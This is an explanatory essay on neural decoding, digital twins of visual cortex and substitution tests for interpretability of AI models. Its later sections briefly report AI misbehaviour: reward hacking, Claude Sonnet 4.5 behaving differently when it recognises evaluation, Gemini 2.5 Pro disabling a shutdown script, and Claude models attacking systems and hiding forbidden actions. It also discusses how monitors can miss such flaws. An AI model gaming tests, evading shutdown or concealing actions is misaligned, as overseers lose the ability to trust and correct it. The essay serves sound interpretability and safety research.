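Decoding experiments on brains usually use functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Researchers train a linear classifier on the pattern across many voxels and test whether it can tell, for example, which of two striped patterns a person was looking at. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) criticises an inference often drawn from such results, which it calls the decoder's dictum. The dictum holds that if information can be decoded from a pattern of activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information.

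Their main objection is that researchers rarely know what a classifier is using. Classifiers can decode the orientation of edges from the primary visual cortex, V1, and neurons there do respond to orientation, which seems to fit the dictum. But the voxels are too coarse to resolve the columns of neurons that share a preferred orientation, so it is unclear why decoding works. The classifier might be using slight differences in how voxels sample the columns, large-scale biases in V1's map of the visual field, or responses to the edges of the stimulus. Some of these would be accidents of the measurement that the brain could not use.

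Motion is a clearer problem for the dictum. Most neurons in area V5/MT+ signal the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1. Yet in one study that Ritchie and colleagues cite, a classifier was 86% accurate with V1 data and only 65% accurate with V5/MT+ data. Ranking the two areas by decoding accuracy would wrongly identify V1 as the specialist in motion.

A 2007 experiment by Williams and colleagues provides more direct evidence that information can go unused. People judged the shapes of objects while in a scanner. The shape's category could be decoded from the early visual areas and from the lateral occipital cortex, a later area that responds to objects. Patterns in the early areas were equally informative whether or not the person answered correctly, but the category could be decoded from the lateral occipital cortex only on correct trials. This suggests that only the later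 area's information was guiding the answers, although the experimenters did not test this by altering either area.

The dictum can fail even when the decoded information is linked to behaviour, because information the brain doesn't use may be correlated with information it does use. Suppose c, the bit on the disconnected wire, happened to equal a XOR b on 90% of trials. A decoder that read c would then predict the system's behaviour 90% of the time, but scrambling c would still not change that behaviour.

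Ritchie and colleagues would be more persuaded if the structure of the activity predicted behaviour in line with a psychological theory. For example, people categorise an object faster when the activity pattern it evokes lies further from the classifier's boundary, as they should if such objects are easier for the brain to tell apart. Such results are better evidence than decoding accuracy alone, but they are still correlational, and Ritchie and colleagues do not think they are sufficient.

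Researchers who train probes on AI models can read every activation exactly, so they avoid the problem of coarse voxels, but they still have to show that the model uses what the probe finds. The verbal explanations of GPT-2's neurons mostly failed this kind of test when Huang and colleagues altered the neurons.

Qwen3-8B may be a newer example of a model that contains information it doesn't use. Bazzani and Mossing got better answers from it when they gave it descriptions of its own activations than when they gave it the original text. But the decoder that produced the descriptions may have worked out some of those answers itself, much as Sutter and colleagues' most flexible mappings learned a task that the random networks had not.

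### The case for decoding

Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, give a good defence of decoding with simple decoders. A linear decoder adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, which is roughly what a neuron does. If such a decoder can recover a variable, then a neuron that receives enough of the same activity could recover it too. Neuroscientists call such information "explicit".

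The format of information matters because the amount of it can only fall as signals pass through the visual system. The retina contains everything a person needs to tell cats from dogs, but in a form that a linear decoder can't use. A decoder trained on retinal activity from one picture of a cat and one of a dog will probably distinguish those two pictures, because they are different images, but it should fail on new cats and dogs. A decoder trained on activity from later visual areas may succeed on new animals too, which would show that the intervening stages have made the category explicit. A substitute for the entire visual system could pass every test without revealing where this happens.

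Decoding also has a statistical advantage. Experimenters test the decoder on new data, so a false assumption about the noise will normally make it less accurate. They are therefore more likely to miss information that is present than to report information that is absent.

This defence shows that information is available to later neurons, but not that they use it. In the disconnected wire example, c is as explicit as a variable can be, yet nothing uses it. Ritchie and colleagues also doubt that using only linear decoders is much of a safeguard, because these decoders are very good at finding any difference between two sets of patterns.

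Decoding can also mislead researchers about the format of a representation. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation that successfully decoded the binary representation of numbers from their decimal features. Decoding worked because the two formats are systematically related. A researcher who assumed that the brain itself must use the features used for decoding would have reached the wrong conclusion.

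A decoder's success also doesn't show which parts of the recording carry the information. Suppose voxel 1 contains a signal plus noise, and voxel 2 contains only the same noise. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 3, the voxels' values are 4 and 3, and subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal. The decoder therefore gives voxel 2 a large negative weight, although that voxel contains no information about the stimulus. Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn against treating such weights as a map of where the information is.

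They also warn about decoders that reconstruct whole images. A decoder restricted to realistic photographs will produce one even when the brain region supplies very little detail. The rest comes from information about photographs already built into the decoder. The invented names in some natural language autoencoders' descriptions may have a similar origin.

A failure to decode is weak evidence that information is absent. Dubois and colleagues compared functional MRI with recordings from single neurons in face-responsive areas of the macaque brain. In the areas furthest forward, the neurons strongly represented whose face it was, but a decoder could not recover this from the MRI data.

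Kriegeskorte and Douglas say that decoding reveals the products of a region's computation but only weakly constrains theories about the process. This limited defence seems right, because knowing what information is available, and where, narrows down which circuits are worth replacing or altering. Decoding is a less reliable guide to what to write back, as the mixed results of the hippocampal team's category patterns showed.

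### Decoding a microprocessor

Besides removing transistors from the simulated 6502 microprocessor, Jonas and Kording recorded all 3,510 transistors while the chip started up its games. They treated each switch from off to on as a spike, then analysed the recordings as if they came from a brain.

Jonas and Kording first looked for tuning by plotting each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. The ones they examined had no direct role in setting it, although a neuroscientist might conclude from the tuning that they did. The tuning probably arose because both the transistors' activity and the screen's brightness varied between stages of the game.

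Next they reduced the whole chip's activity to six underlying patterns and compared these with 25 signals of known purpose. Some patterns closely matched the chip's clock, which synchronizes its operations. Another matched the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it.

The match with the clock shows a further limit of decoding. Unlike the disconnected wire, the clock is essential to the processor. The decoded variable is real and the system uses it, but we learn almost nothing from this about how the chip adds two numbers or carries out an instruction. The simulator can also stand in for the chip, so decoding and substitution can both succeed on one system without explaining it.

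A method for working out which regions influence which others had mixed results. It correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. But in the game Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

One objection is that brains differ from microprocessors because they evolved, their neurons are noisy and varied, and their regions may be more specialised. Jonas and Kording accept many of these differences but point out that several should make the chip easier to analyse. A better objection, which they partly make themselves, is that the chip only started three games. An experimenter who could make it repeat a single operation might have learned much more. Their results are therefore strong evidence against using these methods routinely, but weaker evidence that a careful experimenter would fail with them.

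### Digital twins of the visual cortex

A digital twin is an artificial network trained to predict the activity of particular neurons in a particular animal. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, built some of the most accurate ones so far. They recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice watching films. They trained a shared core, the part of the network that does most of the visual processing, on more than 900 minutes of data from eight of the mice. To make a twin of a new mouse, they kept the core fixed and fitted only the parts that handle the animal's viewpoint, its behaviour (such as running) and its individual neurons.

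They scored the twins with a normalised correlation:

score = correlation between predicted and recorded activity ÷ highest correlation a perfect model could reach

The correction is necessary because neurons respond a little differently each time an animal sees the same film. If noise limits even a perfect model to a correlation of 0.6, a twin with a correlation of 0.39 scores 0.65 after correction.

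With the shared core, twins of new mice needed less than 30 minutes of recordings to pass 0.65 on new films, while models trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour. The twins also predicted responses to kinds of stimulus that were not used in training, including moving dots, flashing dots and drifting striped patches. For the striped patches, they passed 0.55 after 16 minutes of training on natural films. This is a good answer to the problem with the OR circuit, because Wang and colleagues changed D and the predictions stayed fairly accurate.

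The digital twin experiment was not a substitution test. Nobody silenced a mouse's visual cortex and sent the twin's predictions to the rest of its brain, so the experiment can't show whether the mouse would see normally with the twin in place. A high score also doesn't show whether the remaining errors matter. They could be in activity that later brain areas don't use, in which case a mouse might hardly notice the replacement, or they could be in the few signals it needs to recognise a predator.

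A twin's internal values also don't have to match the quantities neuroscientists measure. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* reports that twins tend to place each neuron's patch of the visual scene closer to the middle of the screen than the standard measurement does. This could be a bias in the twin or a fault in the standard method, which assumes that neurons respond linearly. When the researchers applied the standard method to the twin's predicted responses, the results agreed closely with those from the living neurons, so the twin reproduced the measurement even though its internal value was different.

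Twins are most useful for experiments that would take too long in an animal. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes using them to screen more than a million images for each neuron. It acknowledges that its main limitation is how heavily its conclusions depend on predicted responses. Searching a million images for the most extreme response is also likely to turn up images for which the twin's prediction is wrong. In earlier studies, however, researchers showed living animals the images that twins predicted would be most exciting, and the neurons did respond strongly.

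*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for when such a model is good enough. The model must behave like the animal, and its internal activity must differ from an animal's by no more than the activity of two animals differs. By this measure, some models reach about 90% of the similarity between animals in parts of the monkey and mouse visual cortex, but they fall far short in a frontal area of the monkey brain.

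Comparing a model with the natural variation between brains is sensible, since a model that matched one mouse perfectly would match the next one poorly. But this standard is stricter than a substitution test in one way, because a model of the three-bit circuit that left out the useless copy of c could fail it and still work perfectly as a replacement. It is also looser, because a model could match the recorded activity without anyone showing that this activity produces the behaviour. And a model can pass more easily when the experimenters have recorded only a few animals, because it passes if the test finds no significant difference.

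### Does better prediction cost understanding?

Twins and similar networks predict neural activity much better than older models but are much harder to understand. Chirimuuta (2020) argues in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* that this is a lasting trade-off in the part of neuroscience that models what neurons compute.

One of her examples is decoding arm movements from activity in the motor cortex. The first widely used method assumed that each neuron has a preferred direction and that its firing counts toward movement in that direction. If a neuron that prefers downward movement fires strongly and one that prefers leftward movement fires moderately, the arm should move down and somewhat to the left. Anyone can make this prediction without a computer. Later decoders used recurrent neural networks, which moved a cursor faster and more accurately and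 coped better with day-to-day changes in the neurons' responses. But the people who built these networks could not say, even roughly, how firing related to movement.

Chirimuuta takes this test of understanding from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. She doesn't expect better interpretability methods to remove the trade-off, because even if researchers could write out the equation that a trained network computes, it would have too many nonlinear terms to give them much sense of how the neurons behave.

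Her view implies that a false model can provide more understanding than an accurate one. The voting model, for example, wrongly assumes that the motor cortex has equal numbers of neurons for every direction. Chirimuuta thinks people can grasp something as complicated as the brain only through such simplifications. She limits the claim to systems with complex nonlinear behaviour, particularly when scientists want to predict them outside the laboratory. Even there, the trade-off may be mild for some circuits. Nirenberg and Pandarinath's retinal encoder, a simple model of the older kind, performed well on natural films.

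Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that Chirimuuta has confused understanding a model with using a model to understand something else. They imagine a quantity that depends on five factors. Bob predicts it by adding two of them, and he understands his model perfectly. Alice uses four, with a different weight for each, and sometimes mixes up the weights. If every factor equals 1 and the true value is 2.7, Bob predicts 2, and Alice predicts 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 2.6 when she does the sum correctly. Crook and Kästner conclude that Alice understands the quantity better than Bob does, even though she understands her model less well than he understands his.

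The distinction is sound, but the example gives little support to their conclusion. It measures understanding by predictive accuracy, and Chirimuuta wants to separate the two. Alice's model is also a short weighted sum of named factors, so by Chirimuuta's standards it is very intelligible. A fairer comparison would give Alice a network with millions of weights and no labels.

Crook and Kästner have better evidence in real cases. Kozachkov and colleagues trained recurrent networks to hold items in memory, some with synapses that changed briefly after use and some without. Both kinds coped with distractions. The networks with changeable synapses lost their abilities more gradually when the researchers removed connections, and their activity was more like activity in the prefrontal cortex. The researchers learned something about memory without having to read the networks' weights, because they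 knew the one difference they had built into them.

Crook and Kästner also propose taking trained networks apart to get ideas about the brain, and they cite the InceptionV1 curve detectors as proof that this can work. Willeke and colleagues searched for the images that most excited neurons in macaque V4, a mid-level visual area, and found groups of neurons that preferred eyes, fur or curves. Single units in InceptionV1 had strikingly similar preferences. Researchers might therefore use the network to find further properties to look for in V4, such as responses to boundaries between colours.

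The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Crook and Kästner accept that the better an individual model predicts, the harder it may be to understand, and they treat it as an empirical question whether complex models will lead to deeper understanding. Chirimuuta asks what a scientist can learn from a predictive model alone, while they ask what a field can learn by combining it with other models and experiments. Chirimuuta's narrower question is usually the relevant one for a substitution test, because the test evaluates a single model.

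Taking a network apart will help only if it contains a principle to find. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes an experiment in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' future positions very accurately. But when the researchers trained it further to give the forces on the planets, its answers implied different laws of gravity for different parts of the data. The extra training may have failed to bring out something the network had learned. But if the network had learned a patchwork of rules, even a perfect account of its workings would not have included Newton's law.

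## What substitution tests can support in claims about AI models

Vafa and colleagues' transformer predicted planetary orbits accurately, but this did not show that it had learned Newton's law. With language models, too, researchers can easily describe evidence for one claim in words that suggest a stronger one.

### Five claims and the evidence each needs

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
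| A concept is readable from the model | A probe that finds it in new examples |
| The model uses the concept | A change to the activations that changes the behaviour as predicted |
| A circuit is enough for a task | Near-normal performance with everything else out of action |
| A substitute works on new kinds of input | A close match on inputs unlike those used to fit it |
| A person can state the algorithm | A readable rule that predicts the outputs and the steps in between |

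In reward hacking, a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it in real time. The probes are evidence that the information can be read from the activations. The word "know" suggests that the model also uses this information, which a probe can't show. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which models encoded linguistic properties that they didn't need for their training task. A monitor for reward hacking doesn't require evidence that the model uses the information, as long as the signal keeps appearing when the model cheats.

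To show that a model uses a feature, researchers have to change that feature. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a preliminary experiment on 129 two-option questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku normally answered correctly. When a sentence before the question suggested that the user would use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. Suppressing a single feature associated with refusal brought accuracy back to 93%. This is good evidence that the feature contributes to the wrong answers, though the researchers altered the original model and did not replace any part of it.

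The best-known claim that a circuit is enough for a task concerns how GPT-2 chooses names. The team that found the circuit ablated everything else, and the model kept 87% of its preference for the right name. Miller and colleagues showed that this figure depends heavily on the method of ablation.

Claims about new kinds of input are harder to support. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) weakened a signal from earlier neurons and fitted straight lines to the contributions that parts of a model made to its answer at three signal strengths. The lines predicted the contributions at two other strengths with a typical error of 9% of each part's range, but those strengths lay between the fitted ones, and the prompts all came from the same task. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested different kinds of input. The team expected probes built on sparse autoencoder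 features to cope better with unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but by and large they did not, as Nanda (2025) reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

The small network that adds modulo 113 is still the clearest example of a model whose algorithm researchers have stated. Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations in its middle layer with values from a formula, and accuracy did not change. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a person might solve such sums with simple carries, and that researchers understood the network's method only in retrospect. Testing only the methods people use would therefore not have revealed it.

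### Why substitution is easier than in a brain

As Sharkey and colleagues say, interpretability researchers have a level of access and control that is impossible in biological systems. They can record every activation in a model, whereas the electrodes for the hippocampal prosthesis recorded only a few dozen CA3 neurons.

Researchers can also run the original AI model and the version containing the substitute on exactly the same input. If they fix any random choices, every difference between the two outputs comes from the substitute. A rat never repeats a trial exactly, because it gets tired, thirsty or more practised.

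Substitution tests on AI models benefit most from frozen weights, because a frozen network can't learn to make up for a bad substitute, whereas the animal's neurons could in the lamprey example. This protection is weaker over a long conversation, because the model's own words become part of its input. An early error can then affect later output, and the model may adjust to patterns in the earlier text without any change to its weights.

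### Later layers can compensate for a missing part

Even with frozen weights, some parts of a network can make up for the loss of another. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This occurred even in models trained without dropout, a method that encourages such backups by switching off random parts of the network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

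*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how well Pythia-1B compensates for the loss of individual attention heads, over a million tokens of text. The model compensated for the loss of many heads, though a small change in the output remained. This happened even for some heads in the last layer, which have no attention or MLP layers after them. Normalisation probably explains some of this. It rescales the residual stream before the output, so removing one contribution can make the others larger.

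A worthless substitute can look good if other parts of the model compensate for it. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) re-examined GPT-2's name-choosing circuit and ablated the three attention heads that contribute most to writing the correct name to the output. The model's preference for that name, originally 2.57, changed by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated. A substitute for the three heads that did nothing would therefore preserve about 89% of the preference. A fairer test would freeze the backup heads at their normal outputs so that they could not respond. When Gong and colleagues froze the backups they had identified, removing the three heads sharply reduced the preference.

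Researchers have to find the backups before they can freeze them. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component if researchers measure each component separately in the intact model. Their method therefore measures the effect of ablating each head twice:

growth = effect with the three main heads removed − effect with them present

If ablating a head changes the output by 0.05 normally and by 0.35 once the main heads are gone, its growth is 0.30. Ranking heads by growth placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, while the best method that used only the intact model did so 67% of the time. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the backups were specific to the heads they replaced.

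Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensating parts don't switch on after an ablation, because they were already opposing the missing part. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the answer. For later components, the researchers found that

E = own + γλ

E is the component's contribution to the right answer, and λ is the strength of the signal from those one or two neurons. λ is 1 when the signal is normal, 0 when it is halfway between its values for the true and false versions of a statement, and −1 when those two values are swapped. Each component has one fixed value of γ and two values of its own, one for true statements and one for false ones.

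Suppose that, for true statements, a component's own contribution is −0.5 and its γ is −1.5. At normal strength (λ = 1) the component contributes −2, so it works against the right answer. At λ = 0 it contributes −0.5, and at λ = −1 it contributes 1. The component follows the same rule throughout, although its change of sign can look like compensation. Of the 81 components the signal could reach, 68 had a reliable slope; 52 of these opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it.

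The same rule could produce a backup component that appears dormant. If own is 1 and γ is −1, the component contributes nothing at normal strength and 1 at λ = 0. The two papers may therefore be describing much the same effect. That would be encouraging for substitution tests, because researchers could measure a fixed response in advance and allow for it. Ahmad and colleagues could partly predict the size of γ from the model's weights. However, the linear relationship holds only for λ between −1 and 1, and a bad substitute could push the network outside that range.

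### What 10,000 clean trials show

Suppose someone builds a substitute that matches the original in 10,000 independent trials without a single mismatch. If the true mismatch rate is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)^10,000. The highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 10,000 = 0.03%

A rate of 0.03% would produce 300,000 mismatches in a billion responses. Lowering the limit to 1,000 in a billion would take about 3 million trials without a mismatch. That is feasible with software, but lowering it to one in a billion would take about 3 billion.

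These figures assume that the trials are independent. If the 10,000 prompts were 100 variations on each of 100 templates, and the variations tended to pass or fail together, the evidence would be closer to that from 100 trials. The limit would then be about 3%, or 30 million mismatches in a billion responses.

Many mismatches would be harmless, such as a different choice of synonym, but the harmful ones may be concentrated in inputs the test hardly covers. Suppose the substitute fails only on one unusual request, which makes up one in a million of the prompts the test samples from. A test of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it, but a user who makes only that request will see a failure every time. The 0.03% limit holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs.

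A substitute can match a model on tests and still differ from it elsewhere if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognising that it was being evaluated. The researchers then subtracted from its activations a direction associated with being evaluated, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. This experiment tested behaviour and did not involve a substitute, but a substitute that could never misbehave would have matched the model's 0% rate on the unaltered tests.

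### How much understanding to aim for

No practical number of trials can rule out a rare failure on unfamiliar inputs, so some researchers want to understand the mechanism instead. A correct account of it could, in principle, cover inputs that nobody has tested, as Gross and colleagues' compact proofs do for tiny networks.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a related argument about deception. He compared looking for it in a model's outward behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but is very unreliable. He wanted an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems. He expected it within 5 to 10 years, and set Anthropic the goal of developing interpretability that could "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. That goal demands less than complete understanding,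 since good enough decoders might meet it.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, who worked on the InceptionV1 curve detectors and is now at Goodfire, makes the most optimistic current case for full reverse engineering. Cammarata argues that the field was wrong to think networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and that many apparent mixtures come from a neuron's gradual growth during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (roughly, a neuron's positive and negative responses counted separately) have one main function. In the 2023 project in which GPT-4 explained GPT-2's neurons, the interpretable share was about 1.7% by the most generous measure.

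If this is right, researchers could study the original network directly, without first training a transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski's results with a few dozen original neurons per layer also suggest this. But Cammarata warns that the 90% depends on what counts as one job. Even labeling every neuron would only produce a list of parts. To support a claim about the algorithm, researchers would have to predict what the neurons compute together, then replace them with those predictions and see whether the model still works.

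Google DeepMind's interpretability team has given up on near-complete reverse engineering as its main goal. Nanda, who leads the team, writes that it was disappointed by the progress of ambitious reverse engineering, including its own, and that most existing techniques struggle with large models, long chains of reasoning and models that act as agents. The team now prefers "pragmatic" interpretability, in which researchers start from a safety problem, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first.

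Part of the team's reasoning concerns substitution scores. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found designs that reconstructed activations more accurately. But the error was still above zero, and the team could not tell what lowering it meant for understanding. It learned more from tasks such as the one with unfamiliar data.

Researchers can test some explanations of a model's behavior with simple methods, without knowing anything about its circuits. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was due to shut it down. Researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions were the cause. When they changed the prompt to state that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

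One commenter objected that research chosen for its foreseeable impact tends to miss the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted where their discoveries would lead. The team accepts that this might be true and that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. In a podcast interview quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda sees no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the robust guarantees that some people want.

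Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. According to Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of the mechanisms of neural networks, but now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so investigators who read its written reasoning may miss more. Another reason is that Claude models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to this. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be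 a primary line of defence.

The argument for settling for useful decoding is that it works on the models people are worried about now. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output. They confirmed their findings with independent methods. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and agents with the autoencoders did better than those without. An investigator who treats each description as a lead to check can tolerate some false ones.

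*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, argues against this compromise. It says that researchers who judge interpretability by practical results keep methods that beat simpler ones and neglect methods that produce understanding. It adds that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given description, and that the translator may invent the thoughts a monitor is looking for. The worry about invention is well supported, given how many false claims Lek and colleagues found. The worry about neglect is more speculative, because practical tests can also reward understanding, for example when investigators have to discover a goal that someone has hidden in a model.

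Decoding seems good enough to raise an alarm that people can check in other ways. It is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because a monitor that raises no alarm may have missed the problem. Planting known flaws helps measure how often a monitor misses them, but one that catches all of 100 independently planted flaws could still miss up to 3% of similar ones. Flaws that arise on their own during training may not be similar to the planted ones.
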